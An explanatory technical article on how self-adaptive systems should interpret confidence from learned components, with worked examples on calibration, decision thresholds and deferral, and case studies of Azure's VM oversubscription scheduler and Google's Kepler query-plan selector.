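# Uncertainty and confidence in learned components that propose adaptations

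## What a learned adaptation component reports and how to act on it

A self-adaptive system is a computer system that changes its own settings, structure or plan while it runs, so that it keeps meeting its goals when conditions change. Each such change is an adaptation. For example, a cloud service might rent extra servers before a busy evening, or a warehouse robot might take another route around an obstacle. Engineers wrote the rules for these changes by hand for a long time, but many systems now contain a proposer, a component that has learned from data and either suggests an adaptation or supplies the prediction it is based on.

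Proposers make mistakes, so many attach a confidence to their output, which is a number or label for how likely some claim is to be true. The software that receives the proposal, called the downstream logic, can then execute it, pass it to a human operator, or take a default action, called the fallback. The right choice depends on which claim the confidence is about, how closely the reported confidence matches how often such claims turn out to be true, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

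### The adaptation loop and its learned parts

Engineers usually divide a self-adaptive system into a managed system, which does the work that users want, and a managing system, which watches it and changes it through a feedback loop. The loop's name, MAPE-K, stands for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and shared knowledge. Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021), in *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe its parts as follows. The monitor collects data on the managed system and its surroundings and updates the knowledge. The analyser uses that knowledge to check whether the system needs to change and, if so, evaluates the alternative configurations. The planner selects the best one and works out the steps, and the executor carries them out. People can perform some of these functions, or only watch and step in when needed.

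For example, a shop might sell concert tickets online from rented servers. Each afternoon, a learned forecaster estimates the probability that visitors will overload the shop that evening. The proposed adaptation is to rent extra servers until midnight, and the fallback is to change nothing. Gheibi and colleagues use a similar cloud service to distinguish a learning problem (predicting the workload) from an adaptation problem (keeping users satisfied at low cost while the workload changes). A component can solve the learning problem well without solving the adaptation problem. In the 109 studies they reviewed, machine learning was mostly used to update adaptation rules and policies or to manage resources.

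Language models are now used in every part of the adaptation loop. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists uses that include turning raw logs into structured data for monitoring, reasoning from documentation for planning, and explaining decisions to operators.

One component can propose an adaptation while another produces the confidence. In *POLARIS*, by Pandey, Gupta and colleagues (2025), a language model manages a test web system. When response time reaches 900 milliseconds, above the limit of 750, a fixed rule first reduces the quality of service to stabilise the system. The language model then proposes an extra server, and a separate Bayesian model gives a probability distribution over the resulting state. A verifier rejects any plan that breaks a hard constraint, such as a maximum of three servers.

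Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, go further and do not use the language model's own confidence at all. The model writes a controller, and a checking program computes the worst-case probability that the controller meets each requirement. In their worked example, one controller has a worst-case probability of 0.793 where 0.8 is required, so the system rejects it and generates another, which reaches 0.822. If no controller passes, the system postpones the run or, where it can, computes a plan for that one case.

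### Three claims behind one number

Suppose the ticket shop's forecaster displays "80%". An operator could read this in three ways:

- **The forecast claim:** the shop will overload this evening. In a system that handles faults, the equivalent is a diagnosis.
- **The benefit claim:** renting servers will turn out better than the fallback.
- **The evidence claim:** the system has gathered enough information to decide now.

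Any of these can hold while the others fail. The overload may happen at the payment provider, where extra web servers won't help. Or the 80% may fit the traffic figures, but the band has cancelled and nobody has told the system.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for which the forecast claim held but the benefit claim did not. A small language model monitored agents, which are larger language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, and estimated the probability that each task would fail. When the estimate exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to its input. The small model predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94 (a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet on a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, the interventions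 cut one agent's success rate from 64% to about 38%, because they disrupted runs that would have succeeded. A second agent lost at least two percentage points, and a third at best broke even.

The evidence claim is harder to test, because the missing item leaves no trace in what the proposer has read. In *Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems*, Vaidhyanathan, Villegas and colleagues (2026) point to two causes in systems built on language models. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the notes it retrieves from storage may be incomplete or out of date. For an agent that manages cloud infrastructure, they treat outdated notes as the main problem, since room for more text doesn't help when the text is wrong. Theirs is a position paper without measurements, but the mechanism is clear enough, because a confidence computed from outdated notes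 reflects the system as the notes describe it, not as it is now.

Operators need more than a confidence percentage to decide whether to authorise an adaptation. In the approach described in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026), people first review the uncertainty annotations, the supporting evidence and the possible consequences.

### Noise and missing knowledge

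A forecast of 50% can come from inherent randomness (aleatoric uncertainty) or from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer 50% in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, whereas nothing settles the coin flip in advance. Researchers on self-adaptive systems had drawn much the same distinction. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) cites a taxonomy that separates inherent variability from imperfect knowledge.

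The ticket shop's forecaster may report a 50% chance of overload both for an ordinary Friday, when half of a hundred similar Fridays on record had overloads, and for the first sale for a reunion tour, which has no precedent. The difference in evidence hardly matters if the shop must decide immediately, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede. It matters when someone can refuse, delay or look for more information. More old records would not sharpen the Friday forecast, so the shop should weigh the costs and choose. Before the reunion sale, asking the promoter how many fans have registered could move the forecast to 10% or 95%.

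The standard mathematical form measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no event is highest, at one bit, when the probability is 50%. It considers all the models that fit the training data and splits the entropy of their averaged prediction:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the individual models (aleatoric) + mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model (epistemic)

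If two equally plausible models both predict 50%, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model predicts 0% and the other 100%, the average is still 50% and the total is still one bit, but each model alone has zero entropy, so the whole bit is epistemic. Practitioners often approximate this split by comparing an ensemble of separately trained models. A single language model allows no such comparison, so the formula, taken at face value, counts all its uncertainty as aleatoric even when the model lacks a fact, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

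Lin and colleagues also explain why one combined score is a poor guide to action. An ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, since no search can reveal which of two readings the user meant. A missing fact calls for a search or for deferral (passing the decision to a person or another component), because users cannot supply a fact they do not know.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the formula above conflicts with a common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. In the proof, all training examples come from one condition, where outcomes are fair coin flips, and the question concerns another condition, where a hidden bit fixes the outcome. Under the formula, all of the uncertainty is epistemic, but a million more examples from the first condition would leave it unchanged, while one observation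 from the second would eliminate it. Similarly, the shop will not learn about reunion tours by observing more Fridays. An "epistemic" label on a forecast is therefore not enough reason to collect data until someone has worked out which data would help and whether the system can get them.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object more broadly to the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", because researchers have used each for several different quantities. They propose to start from the decision instead, and define uncertainty as the loss one expects after taking the best action given one's beliefs. This expected loss is the variance when the task is to guess a number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the task is to state probabilities and the loss is logarithmic. For a shop deciding whether to rent servers, it is an amount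 of money, which is more useful to know.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whatever the source of the uncertainty, the downstream logic can treat a proposer's reported confidence as a probability only if the proposer is well calibrated. A proposer is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often its claims are true, so that about 70% of the claims it reports with 70% confidence are true. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well confidence separates true claims from false ones, regardless of its absolute level.

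Ten evenings at the ticket shop show the difference. Visitors overload the shop on four of the first five evenings and on one of the last five. Three forecasters gave these probabilities of overload:

| Forecaster | Evenings 1–5 | Evenings 6–10 | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Inflated | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.245 |

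Expected calibration error (ECE) groups forecasts of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The inflated forecaster gave 0.9 where the frequency was 0.8 and 0.6 where it was 0.2, so its gaps are 0.1 and 0.4 and its ECE is 0.25. The other two forecasters have no gaps.

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen evening with an overload received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen evening without one, with ties counting half. The ten evenings form 25 pairs of one evening with an overload and one without. The informative forecaster ranks 16 pairs correctly and ties on 8, which gives 20 out of 25, or 0.8. The inflated forecaster puts the evenings in the same order, so it has the same AUROC.

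The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated because it always reports a 50% chance of overload, and half the evenings brought one. But it cannot distinguish one evening from another, and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a confidence report can guide any decision.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for an overload and 0 otherwise, and lower is better. For the informative forecaster, eight evenings contribute 0.04 each and two contribute 0.64 each, which gives a mean of 0.16. The score equals a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating the cases (the resolution), plus a term that depends only on how common overloads are. This is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16 for the informative forecaster and 0.085 −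 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.245 for the inflated one, whose calibration penalty cancels nearly all of its resolution.

Ten evenings are far too few to assess calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of five independent evenings a 0.8 probability of overload, exactly four overloads will occur only 41% of the time, so a measured ECE above zero is normal in small samples even when the forecaster has no fault. The measured ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the forecasts, and Lin and colleagues report that this choice can change which of two methods looks better.

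### The threshold for acting

To decide whether to rent the servers, the shop needs costs as well as a calibrated forecast. Let *p* be the probability of the problem, *L* the loss if it occurs, *c* the cost of the adaptation, and *e* the probability that the adaptation prevents the loss when the problem is real.

Under the fallback, the expected loss is *pL*. With the adaptation, the shop pays *c* for certain and still suffers the loss when the problem occurs and the remedy fails, which comes to *c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The adaptation is the cheaper choice when

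*c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, that is, when *p* > *c*/(*eL*).

Suppose the extra servers cost 300 euros, an overload loses 1,000 euros of sales, and the servers prevent it with probability 0.8. The threshold is 300/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.375, so the shop should rent at a forecast of 40%, even though an overload is less likely than not. If the benefit claim changed so that the servers worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to 0.6, and the shop should use the fallback at the same forecast.

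If the shop applies the rule to the ten evenings with the informative forecasts, it rents servers on five evenings for 1,500 euros, expects to lose 800 to overloads that the servers fail to prevent, and loses 1,000 on the one overloaded evening when it doesn't rent. The total is 3,300 euros. The constant forecast of 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.375, so the shop rents every evening and its expected total is 4,000. The inflated forecasts rank the evenings well but lead to the same 4,000, because even the lower forecast, 0.6, is above the threshold. Mapping 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 would reduce that total to 3,300, but no correction could do the same for the constant forecast.

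Many unnecessary adaptations do damage beyond their price, which the simple rule leaves out. If acting without need causes an extra loss *h*, the condition becomes *p* > (*c* + *h*)/(*eL* + *h*). If a needless change of servers also cost the shop 200 euros in dropped connections, the threshold would rise from 0.375 to 0.5.

Vasudev and colleagues give a break-even rule of the same form, but with no direct cost. If an intervention rescues a share *r* of failing runs and ruins a share *d* of succeeding runs, it raises the overall success rate when the failure rate exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a simulated household they estimated *r* at about 12% and *d* at about 56%, so the failure rate must be above roughly 82% for intervention to help. The agent failed 89% of the time without help, and the interventions brought a gain of 2.8 percentage points in the best statistically significant case. The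 estimates came from a pilot of 50 tasks, and since only about one run in nine succeeded, the figure for *d* rests on few cases.

Better calibration of the failure forecast did not fix the bad interventions. For one agent, a standard correction reduced the predictor's ECE from 0.355 to 0.150, but on the question-answering tasks the corrected version still did no better than leaving the agent alone. The designers lacked a good estimate of *r* and *d*, which can only come from a comparison with the fallback.

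Such comparisons appear uncommon in practice. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, 2025) finds that most approaches to adaptation decisions consider only the expected benefit. Some also consider the cost of making the change, and very few consider risk.

### Asking before acting

Besides the two options discussed so far, the shop can often withhold the automatic decision and look for help. The simplest version is selective prediction, in which the system uses the proposer's output only when confidence reaches a threshold. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors among the outputs used and a lower answer rate, which is the share of cases in which the system uses the output. C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold for classifiers in 1970. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining to answer has a loss of λ, the classifier should answer when its most likely label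 has a probability of at least 1 − λ. Because the threshold depends on these losses, a value copied from another system reflects that system's losses.

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every refusal. In practice, a refused case goes to a person, who may be right or wrong. Research on learning to defer, which Lin and colleagues summarise, therefore holds that the system should hand over a case when its own expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. This differs from handing over the cases with the lowest confidence, because the person will do no better on some of those and asking would only add the penalty.

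The ticket shop can calculate what advice is worth. Suppose an experienced operator, after looking at the evening's bookings, correctly warns of 90% of overloads and raises a false alarm on 10% of quiet evenings. When the forecast probability of overload is 0.4, the shop would rent if it had no advice, with an expected loss of 380 euros. Following the operator's advice reduces the expected loss to 238 euros. The advice is therefore worth 142 euros, and the shop should ask for it if the operator's time costs less than that.

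At a forecast of 0.05, the same advice is worth nothing, because even a warning raises the probability of an overload only to 0.32. That is still below the threshold, so the shop would keep to the fallback anyway. The advice is also worth nothing at 0.9, because an all-clear lowers the probability only to 0.5 and the shop would still rent. Information has value only where it can change the decision. If each consultation costs 50 euros, the shop needs two thresholds instead of one. It should use the fallback below a forecast of about 0.17, rent without asking above about 0.69, and consult the operator in between.

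The same calculation applies to a load test, a second data source or a short wait for fresher figures. The evidence claim enters the decision here, because the system has enough evidence when no further item it could obtain is worth the time and resources needed to get it. Such an item may well exist if the uncertainty is epistemic, but with the coin-flip kind the shop can sometimes only wait and see. Waiting has a drawback too, because an extra server takes time to start.

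Timing matters still more when decisions follow one another. Lin and colleagues describe intervention advantage, the gain in expected utility from intervening now rather than carrying on. Two situations can have the same probability of failure even though a quick question would rescue one and nothing can rescue the other. A threshold on the probability of failure treats them alike. Such a threshold is the best rule only if the advantage of intervening rises steadily with that probability, which may not hold after an irreversible step. For example, once the ticket shop has crashed and the fans have gone elsewhere, extra servers are worth nothing, even though the forecast of an overload is certain.

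## Azure's scheduler and predictions below a confidence threshold

The ticket shop probably rents virtual machines (VMs), each a share of a physical server in a cloud provider's data centre. A customer may order a VM with eight processor cores and use only two of them on most days. Providers therefore oversubscribe their servers, meaning they sell more cores than the hardware has. When too many customers need their cores at once, every VM on the server can slow down.

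*Resource Central* (Cortez, Bonde et al., 2017) describes a system that helps Microsoft's cloud, Azure, decide how far to oversubscribe. The system learns from records of past virtual machines (VMs) and predicts how a new one will behave, including how much processor time it will use. This works because a VM tends to behave like earlier ones from the same customer. The downstream logic that uses these predictions is Azure's scheduler, which picks a physical server for each VM. The adaptation is to set aside fewer cores than the customer ordered, and the fallback is to set aside all of them.

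### From a score to a number of cores

The scheduler uses a prediction of the VM's 95th-percentile processor use, which is the level that the VM exceeds only 5% of the time. The rule works as follows:

1. A customer orders a VM of a type that Microsoft may oversubscribe, and the scheduler asks Resource Central for a prediction.
2. Resource Central returns one of four usage bands (0–25% of the ordered cores, 25–50%, and so on) and a score for its confidence in that band.
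3. If the score is 0.6 or more, the scheduler counts the top of the band. If the score is lower, or no prediction arrives, it counts the full allocation.
4. The scheduler adds this figure to the figures for the VMs already on a server, and places the new VM there only if the total fits.

Suppose the ticket shop orders eight cores, and Resource Central predicts the 25–50% band with a score of 0.7. The scheduler counts four cores. If the other VMs on a 16-core server already count for 11, the total is 15 and the shop's VM fits. If the score were 0.55 instead, the scheduler would count all eight cores. The total would be 19, so the VM would have to go to another server.

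If the scheduler discards a good prediction, it leaves up to six of the eight cores idle but cannot overload the server. Accepting a prediction that is too low can overload it. Even a correct prediction leaves some risk, because the VM may use more than the scheduler counted for 5% of the time, which is 36 hours in a 30-day month.

The scheduler sets the threshold, while Resource Central supplies only the band and the score. Other programs that use the same predictions can set their own thresholds and ignore predictions that arrive too late.

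### What the threshold and the simulation achieved

For 95th-percentile processor use, discarding predictions with scores below 0.6 gave a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.73. Precision is the share of the remaining predictions that named the right band. Recall is normally the share of all VMs whose band the system still predicts correctly. By that definition, the scheduler would use about 78 of every 100 predictions (0.73/0.94), 73 right and 5 wrong, and would use a fallback for the other 22.

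Microsoft later measured other predictions on a month of data from all Azure VMs. For a VM's lifetime, the models were right 74% of the time without a threshold. Discarding predictions that scored below 0.6 raised precision to 84%, with a recall of 72%. For average processor use, accuracy was about 81% without the threshold and precision was 90% with it. The threshold made less difference to predictions of how long a running VM pauses when Azure moves it to another server. Accuracy was 87% without the threshold, and precision was 90% with it, with a recall of 99%. That recall cannot be the share of all cases predicted correctly, since the models got only 87% right without the threshold. Microsoft may have calculated recall in some other way, so the answer rate of 78% above is only a rough estimate. The gains in precision still suggest that the scores distinguish good predictions from bad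 ones.

Cortez and colleagues tested the scheduling rule by simulating a planned Microsoft deployment, with 336,000 VM arrivals on 880 servers over one month. They compared the rule with a scheduler that never oversubscribed, one that oversubscribed without predictions, and one that received deliberately wrong predictions. With Resource Central's predictions, the scheduler could accommodate more VMs, and servers ran out of processor capacity a sixth as often as when it oversubscribed without predictions. Perfect predictions would not have reduced these shortages further.

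That is a good result for one month of recorded demand, but replaying past demand can miss rare combinations of arrivals and errors. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (2025) presents Sanjesh, a tool that searches for the worst cases. It found scenarios in which prediction errors made a large cloud's allocator use up to 16 more servers per planning period, on average, than it would have with perfect information. The operator's replay tool had found scenarios with only two extra servers.

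### What the score leaves out

Cortez and colleagues report how accurate the predictions were, but not whether the scores were calibrated, so nobody can read the risk of an overload from them. Even calibrated scores would answer a slightly different question from the one the scheduler faces. The score is for the claim that use will fall within the predicted band. The scheduler needs to know whether use will stay below the top of the band, since a VM that uses less than predicted does no harm. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for three eight-core VMs, all with a predicted band of 25–50%:

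| VM | 0–25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75–100% | Score | Chance that 95th-percentile use exceeds four cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The rule counts four cores for both A and B, although B is far riskier. It counts eight for C, which is much safer than B. A better rule would count the fewest cores that the VM has at most, say, a 5% chance of exceeding. It would count four cores for A and C, and eight for B. It would need no new model, but it would need calibrated probabilities for all four bands.

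The value of 0.6 is not based on the harm a wrong prediction would do, either. A threshold based on harm would be higher for a hospital's booking system than for an overnight backup. Microsoft has since made a similar distinction between workloads when managing electric power. *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) describes a method that predicts which VMs run performance-critical work and how busy they will be. The method doubled power oversubscription with minimal effect on the critical workloads.

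### Errors that arrive together

The scheduler makes thousands of these decisions and places many of the VMs on the same servers. Each score describes a single VM, but whether a server overloads depends on all the VMs it hosts.

Suppose a server holds ten VMs, each with a 5% chance of using more cores than the scheduler allowed for, and the server can cope with two such VMs but not three. If the errors are independent, the chance of three or more is about 1.2%. If the VMs all run shops selling tickets for the same tour, they may all exceed their predictions on the same evening. The chance of an overload is then 5%, and the overload is much worse because all ten VMs need extra cores. The average number of errors is 0.5 in both cases, so measuring average accuracy would not reveal the difference.

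In general, if *n* VMs each have a probability *p* of exceeding the prediction, and each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the number of errors is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

For ten VMs, a correlation of only 0.2 makes the variance 2.8 times as large as it would be with independent errors.

Resource Central's errors may be correlated. Its most informative input is the past behaviour of the same customer's VMs, so many predictions can be wrong at once when a customer starts a new kind of work. Reusing predictions can also repeat errors. *Virtual Machine Allocation with Lifetime Predictions* (Barbalho, Kovaleski and colleagues, 2023) describes a related Azure system that stores each prediction and reuses it for matching requests, which covers about 60% of requests. If a customer orders fifty identical VMs, the scheduler may receive the same wrong prediction for all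 of them.

A higher threshold would do little about an error in a shared input, since the resulting predictions can have high confidence scores for every VM. The scheduler could put a customer's VMs on different servers, keep some cores in reserve, or watch for unusual patterns across many predictions.

### Placement that tolerates wrong predictions

Barbalho and colleagues' system predicts whether a VM will run for more than two hours, so that the scheduler can place long-lived VMs more carefully. It also checks recent predictions as a group, which can catch a fault that no single prediction would reveal. If too many recent requests are classified as long-lived (for example, more than half of those in the last ten minutes), the scheduler treats all new VMs as short-lived for a while, which restores the placement rule Azure used before it had predictions. The check affects fewer than 1% of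 requests.

The placement rule also limits the harm from one wrong prediction. The scheduler grades servers by how tightly the new VM would fill them, using five grades for VMs with a long predicted lifetime and three for the others. A wrong prediction therefore makes one placement a little more or less precise. If a prediction takes too long, the scheduler treats the VM as short-lived, because mistaking a short-lived VM for a long-lived one does more harm than the reverse.

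Barbalho and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the problem. Suppose that no VM outlives its predicted lifetime by more than a factor *α*, and that no prediction exceeds the VM's expected lifetime by more than a factor *β*. If the longest lifetime is *μ* times the shortest, a simple algorithm that groups VMs by predicted lifetime has an expected cost of at most

O(*αβ* log(*αβμ*)) × the expected cost of the best schedule in hindsight.

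Here, cost means the number of servers in use, added up over time. Without predictions, no algorithm can guarantee better than a factor of order *μ*, which is far larger when some VMs last a minute and others a month. The bound with predictions worsens gradually as the predictions become less accurate, but it does not apply to the more complicated rule that Azure runs.

In simulations with the real model's errors, the deployed rule improved packing by only 0.6% on average. A more aggressive rule, which tries to put VMs with similar predicted lifetimes on the same server, gained about 1.5% with two lifetime classes and almost nothing with more. Microsoft deployed the less aggressive rule first because it was simple and its gains hardly changed with prediction accuracy. In ten production clusters over three months, VMs with a long predicted lifetime went to servers that were 2% more densely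 packed on average. At Google, *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2025) instead updates its prediction of a VM's remaining lifetime while the VM runs, so that the scheduler can correct earlier mistakes.

### Oversubscription after Resource Central

Resource Central itself went into production. By March 2019, other Azure programs were sending it about 1.5 billion queries a day, at first mostly for predictions of VM lifetimes and of the pauses caused by moving VMs. Microsoft also began oversubscribing processors for some of its own workloads.

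The production rule for processors was still simple in 2025. *ProtoRAIL* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a yes-or-no test of whether expected use is below a threshold, followed by the same rate of oversubscription for all of a client's VMs throughout their lives, and calls it "not risk aware". The proposed replacement, then in pilot use, learns typical patterns of use from past data and sets a rate for each, and experts can correct the patterns. In a replay of two weeks of Microsoft's own workloads, it saved 20.5% of core hours, compared with 5.2% for the production rule, and reduced the share of underpredictions from 7% to 0.2%. *COIN* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from much the same group, presents a method that learns a policy under an explicit constraint on the risk of congestion.

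*Coach* (Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues, 2025) extends Resource Central's system for oversubscribing processors to memory and other resources. It divides the day into six four-hour windows and predicts each VM's use of each resource in each window. The scheduler can then put a VM that is busy at noon beside one that is busy at night, which reduces the chance that both need extra capacity at the same time.

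Each VM then gets a guaranteed portion of memory and can draw the rest from a pool shared with other VMs. The guaranteed portion covers the highest 95th-percentile prediction in any window, rounded up. For example, a VM with 32 gigabytes might have 16 guaranteed and draw up to 12 more from the pool in its busiest window. If there is too little data for a prediction, Coach does not oversubscribe the VM, the same fallback as in Resource Central. But Coach's placement rule has no confidence threshold. Its safety margin comes from the choice of percentile, and Reidys and colleagues chose the 95th after estimating how lower percentiles would add capacity but slow memory access.

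Coach is also designed to handle wrong predictions. Every 20 seconds, it checks each server for signs that VMs are competing for resources, and it predicts shortages up to five minutes ahead. When it detects or predicts one, it can move rarely used data out of memory, enlarge the shared pool or, as a last resort, move a VM to another server. In a test where one VM used more memory than predicted, the shortage made other VMs up to 4.3 times slower without these measures. When Coach acted on its forecasts of the shortage, they were at most 1.3 times slower. Because these measures reduce the harm from a wrong prediction, the scheduler can act on less certain ones. *SOL* (2022) describes an earlier Microsoft framework for keeping learned programs on individual servers safe when something fails in production.

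Coach could host up to about 26% more VMs with little loss of performance. In simulations, it gave VMs too little memory in 1–2% of cases and too little processor capacity in 3–8%. A more aggressive version that used the median instead of the 95th percentile added 9% more capacity but increased memory shortages by two percentage points. These results come from simulations and tests on a production server, because full deployment takes several years. Microsoft started with processors and power, at low rates of oversubscription, and plans to add memory and raise the rates as it gains confidence in the repairs.

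## Google's Kepler and unfamiliar database queries

The ticket shop keeps its events, orders and customers in a database. A query specifies which data the shop wants, but not how to find them. Software called the query optimizer works that out and produces a query plan, which lists the steps in order and the method for each. For example, the shop may want the email address of everyone with a ticket for a certain event. If a club night has 50 ticket holders, the quickest plan is probably to look up each one in the customer table. For a stadium concert with 60,000, it may be much quicker to read the whole customer table once.

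A plan that suits one query can be terrible for another that differs in a single value. Optimizers choose plans by estimating how many rows each step will produce, and these estimates are often wrong, so a learned component that switches plans can save a lot of time. But if it picks a plan suited to a few rows for a query that involves many, the query may take many times longer than before, which database engineers call a regression. In *Kepler*, Doshi, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) call regressions unacceptable in most production settings and describe a Google system, also named Kepler, that aims to avoid them. The system adapts by replacing the database's default plan with one that a model has picked, and its fallback is to keep the default.

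### How Kepler chooses a plan

Kepler works on queries that a program runs again and again with different values, such as the shop's email query with a new event each time. It handles each query template separately:

1. Kepler generates candidate plans by changing the optimizer's row estimates at random. An estimate of 40 rows might become 4 or 400, and the optimizer then produces the plan that would suit the new figure.
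2. It runs the candidates on sample queries and records how long each takes, stopping the slow ones early. It keeps a small set of plans that includes a fast one for nearly every query.
3. It trains a neural network on these times. The network's only inputs are the values in the query, such as an event name or a date. For each plan, it outputs a confidence that the plan is near-optimal.
4. When a new query arrives, Kepler uses the plan with the highest confidence if that confidence is at least 0.9. Otherwise the database uses its default plan.

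If the default plan takes time *d*, the fastest candidate takes *o* and some plan takes *t*, that plan counts as near-optimal when

(*d* − *t*)(1 + *τ*) ≥ *d* − *o*.

With a tolerance *τ* of 0.25, a near-optimal plan must achieve at least 80% of the possible saving. If the default takes 10 seconds and the best candidate takes 2, a plan that takes 3 seconds qualifies and one that takes 4 does not. If every candidate is slower than the default, none qualifies. Because a near-optimal plan is always at least as fast as the default, Kepler's confidence is about the benefit of the adaptation, while the score in Azure's scheduler is only about a forecast.

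### Why a network can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

Confidence helps only if it falls when the model is likely to be wrong, but in ordinary neural networks it often fails to fall on inputs unlike their training data. Kepler's network consists of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so it computes a function made of linear pieces. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that as an input moves ever further in one direction, such a network eventually stays on a single linear piece.

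The network's raw score, the logit, then keeps rising or falling with distance. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) converts it to a confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the training queries cover days 0 to 100, and beyond day 60 a plan's logit rises by 0.05 a day. On day 100 the logit is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. On day 200 the logit is 7 and the confidence is 0.999, although the training data contain nothing after day 100. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that ReLU networks almost always give high confidence far from their data.

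The usual remedy is an ensemble of networks, which lowers the confidence when their predictions differ. This multiplies the computation needed for training and prediction, and it doesn't help if all the networks extrapolate in the same way.

### How SNGP lowers confidence

Kepler instead uses a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), a single network whose confidence depends on how far an input is from its training data. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) justify this with a worst-case argument that if the truth outside the training data could be anything, the safest prediction is to give every answer the same probability. SNGP approximates that prediction in three steps.

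The first step makes distances inside the network follow distances between inputs. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, and an ordinary network may give an unfamiliar input nearly the same list as a familiar one. During training, spectral normalization measures how much each layer's weights can stretch a distance and scales the weights down if the stretch exceeds a limit. Liu and colleagues prove that distinct inputs stay apart in residual networks, where each layer adds a change to its input. If the change stretches distances by at most a factor *α* below 1, it cannot cancel the difference between two inputs. After *n* layers, the distance between them is still between (1 − *α*)^*n* and (1 + *α*)^*n* times the original.

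In the second step, a Gaussian process replaces the output layer. It produces a mean and a variance for the logit, and the variance grows with distance from the training examples. In the simplest case, with one noise-free example and a maximum variance of 4, the variance at distance *r* is 4(1 − e^(−*r*²)). The variance is 0 at the example, 2.5 at a distance of 1 and 3.9 at a distance of 2. An exact Gaussian process becomes very slow with many examples, so SNGP approximates it. Kepler uses 128 randomly chosen features for this approximation.

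The third step uses the variance *σ*² to pull the confidence towards even odds:

corrected logit = logit / √(1 + *πσ*²/8).

Suppose two queries both have a logit of 2.2, which gives a confidence of 0.90. The first is close to the training data and has almost no variance, so its confidence stays at 0.90. The second has a variance of 4, so its logit is divided by 1.60 to give 1.37, and its confidence drops to about 0.80. With a threshold of 0.85, the first query uses the model's plan and the second falls back to the database's own plan. Very far from the training data, the mean logit also shrinks towards zero, which lowers the confidence further.

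Doshi and colleagues describe Kepler's network as a plain feedforward one, to which the proof for residual networks does not apply. Spectral normalization still limits how much a plain layer can stretch distances between inputs, but the layer can map two different inputs to the same point, so an unfamiliar query could still look familiar. Names are a further problem because Kepler represents each one as ten learned numbers, and SNGP can only preserve distances between those numbers.

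Liu and colleagues found that SNGP was better calibrated and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than other single-network methods on image and language tests. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, rates it about equal to an ensemble, with close to the computation of one network. The review also notes that separately trained networks can fit the same data in quite different ways, and SNGP captures only one of those fits.

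### What the fallback prevented and what it cost

The main benchmark, Stack, contains data from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites and 87 query templates. On average (geometric mean over the templates), queries ran 2.41 times as fast with Kepler as with PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Always picking the best candidate plan would have made them about 3.1 times as fast. A second benchmark, TPC-H, did not test the model, because a single plan was good enough for all queries from the same template.

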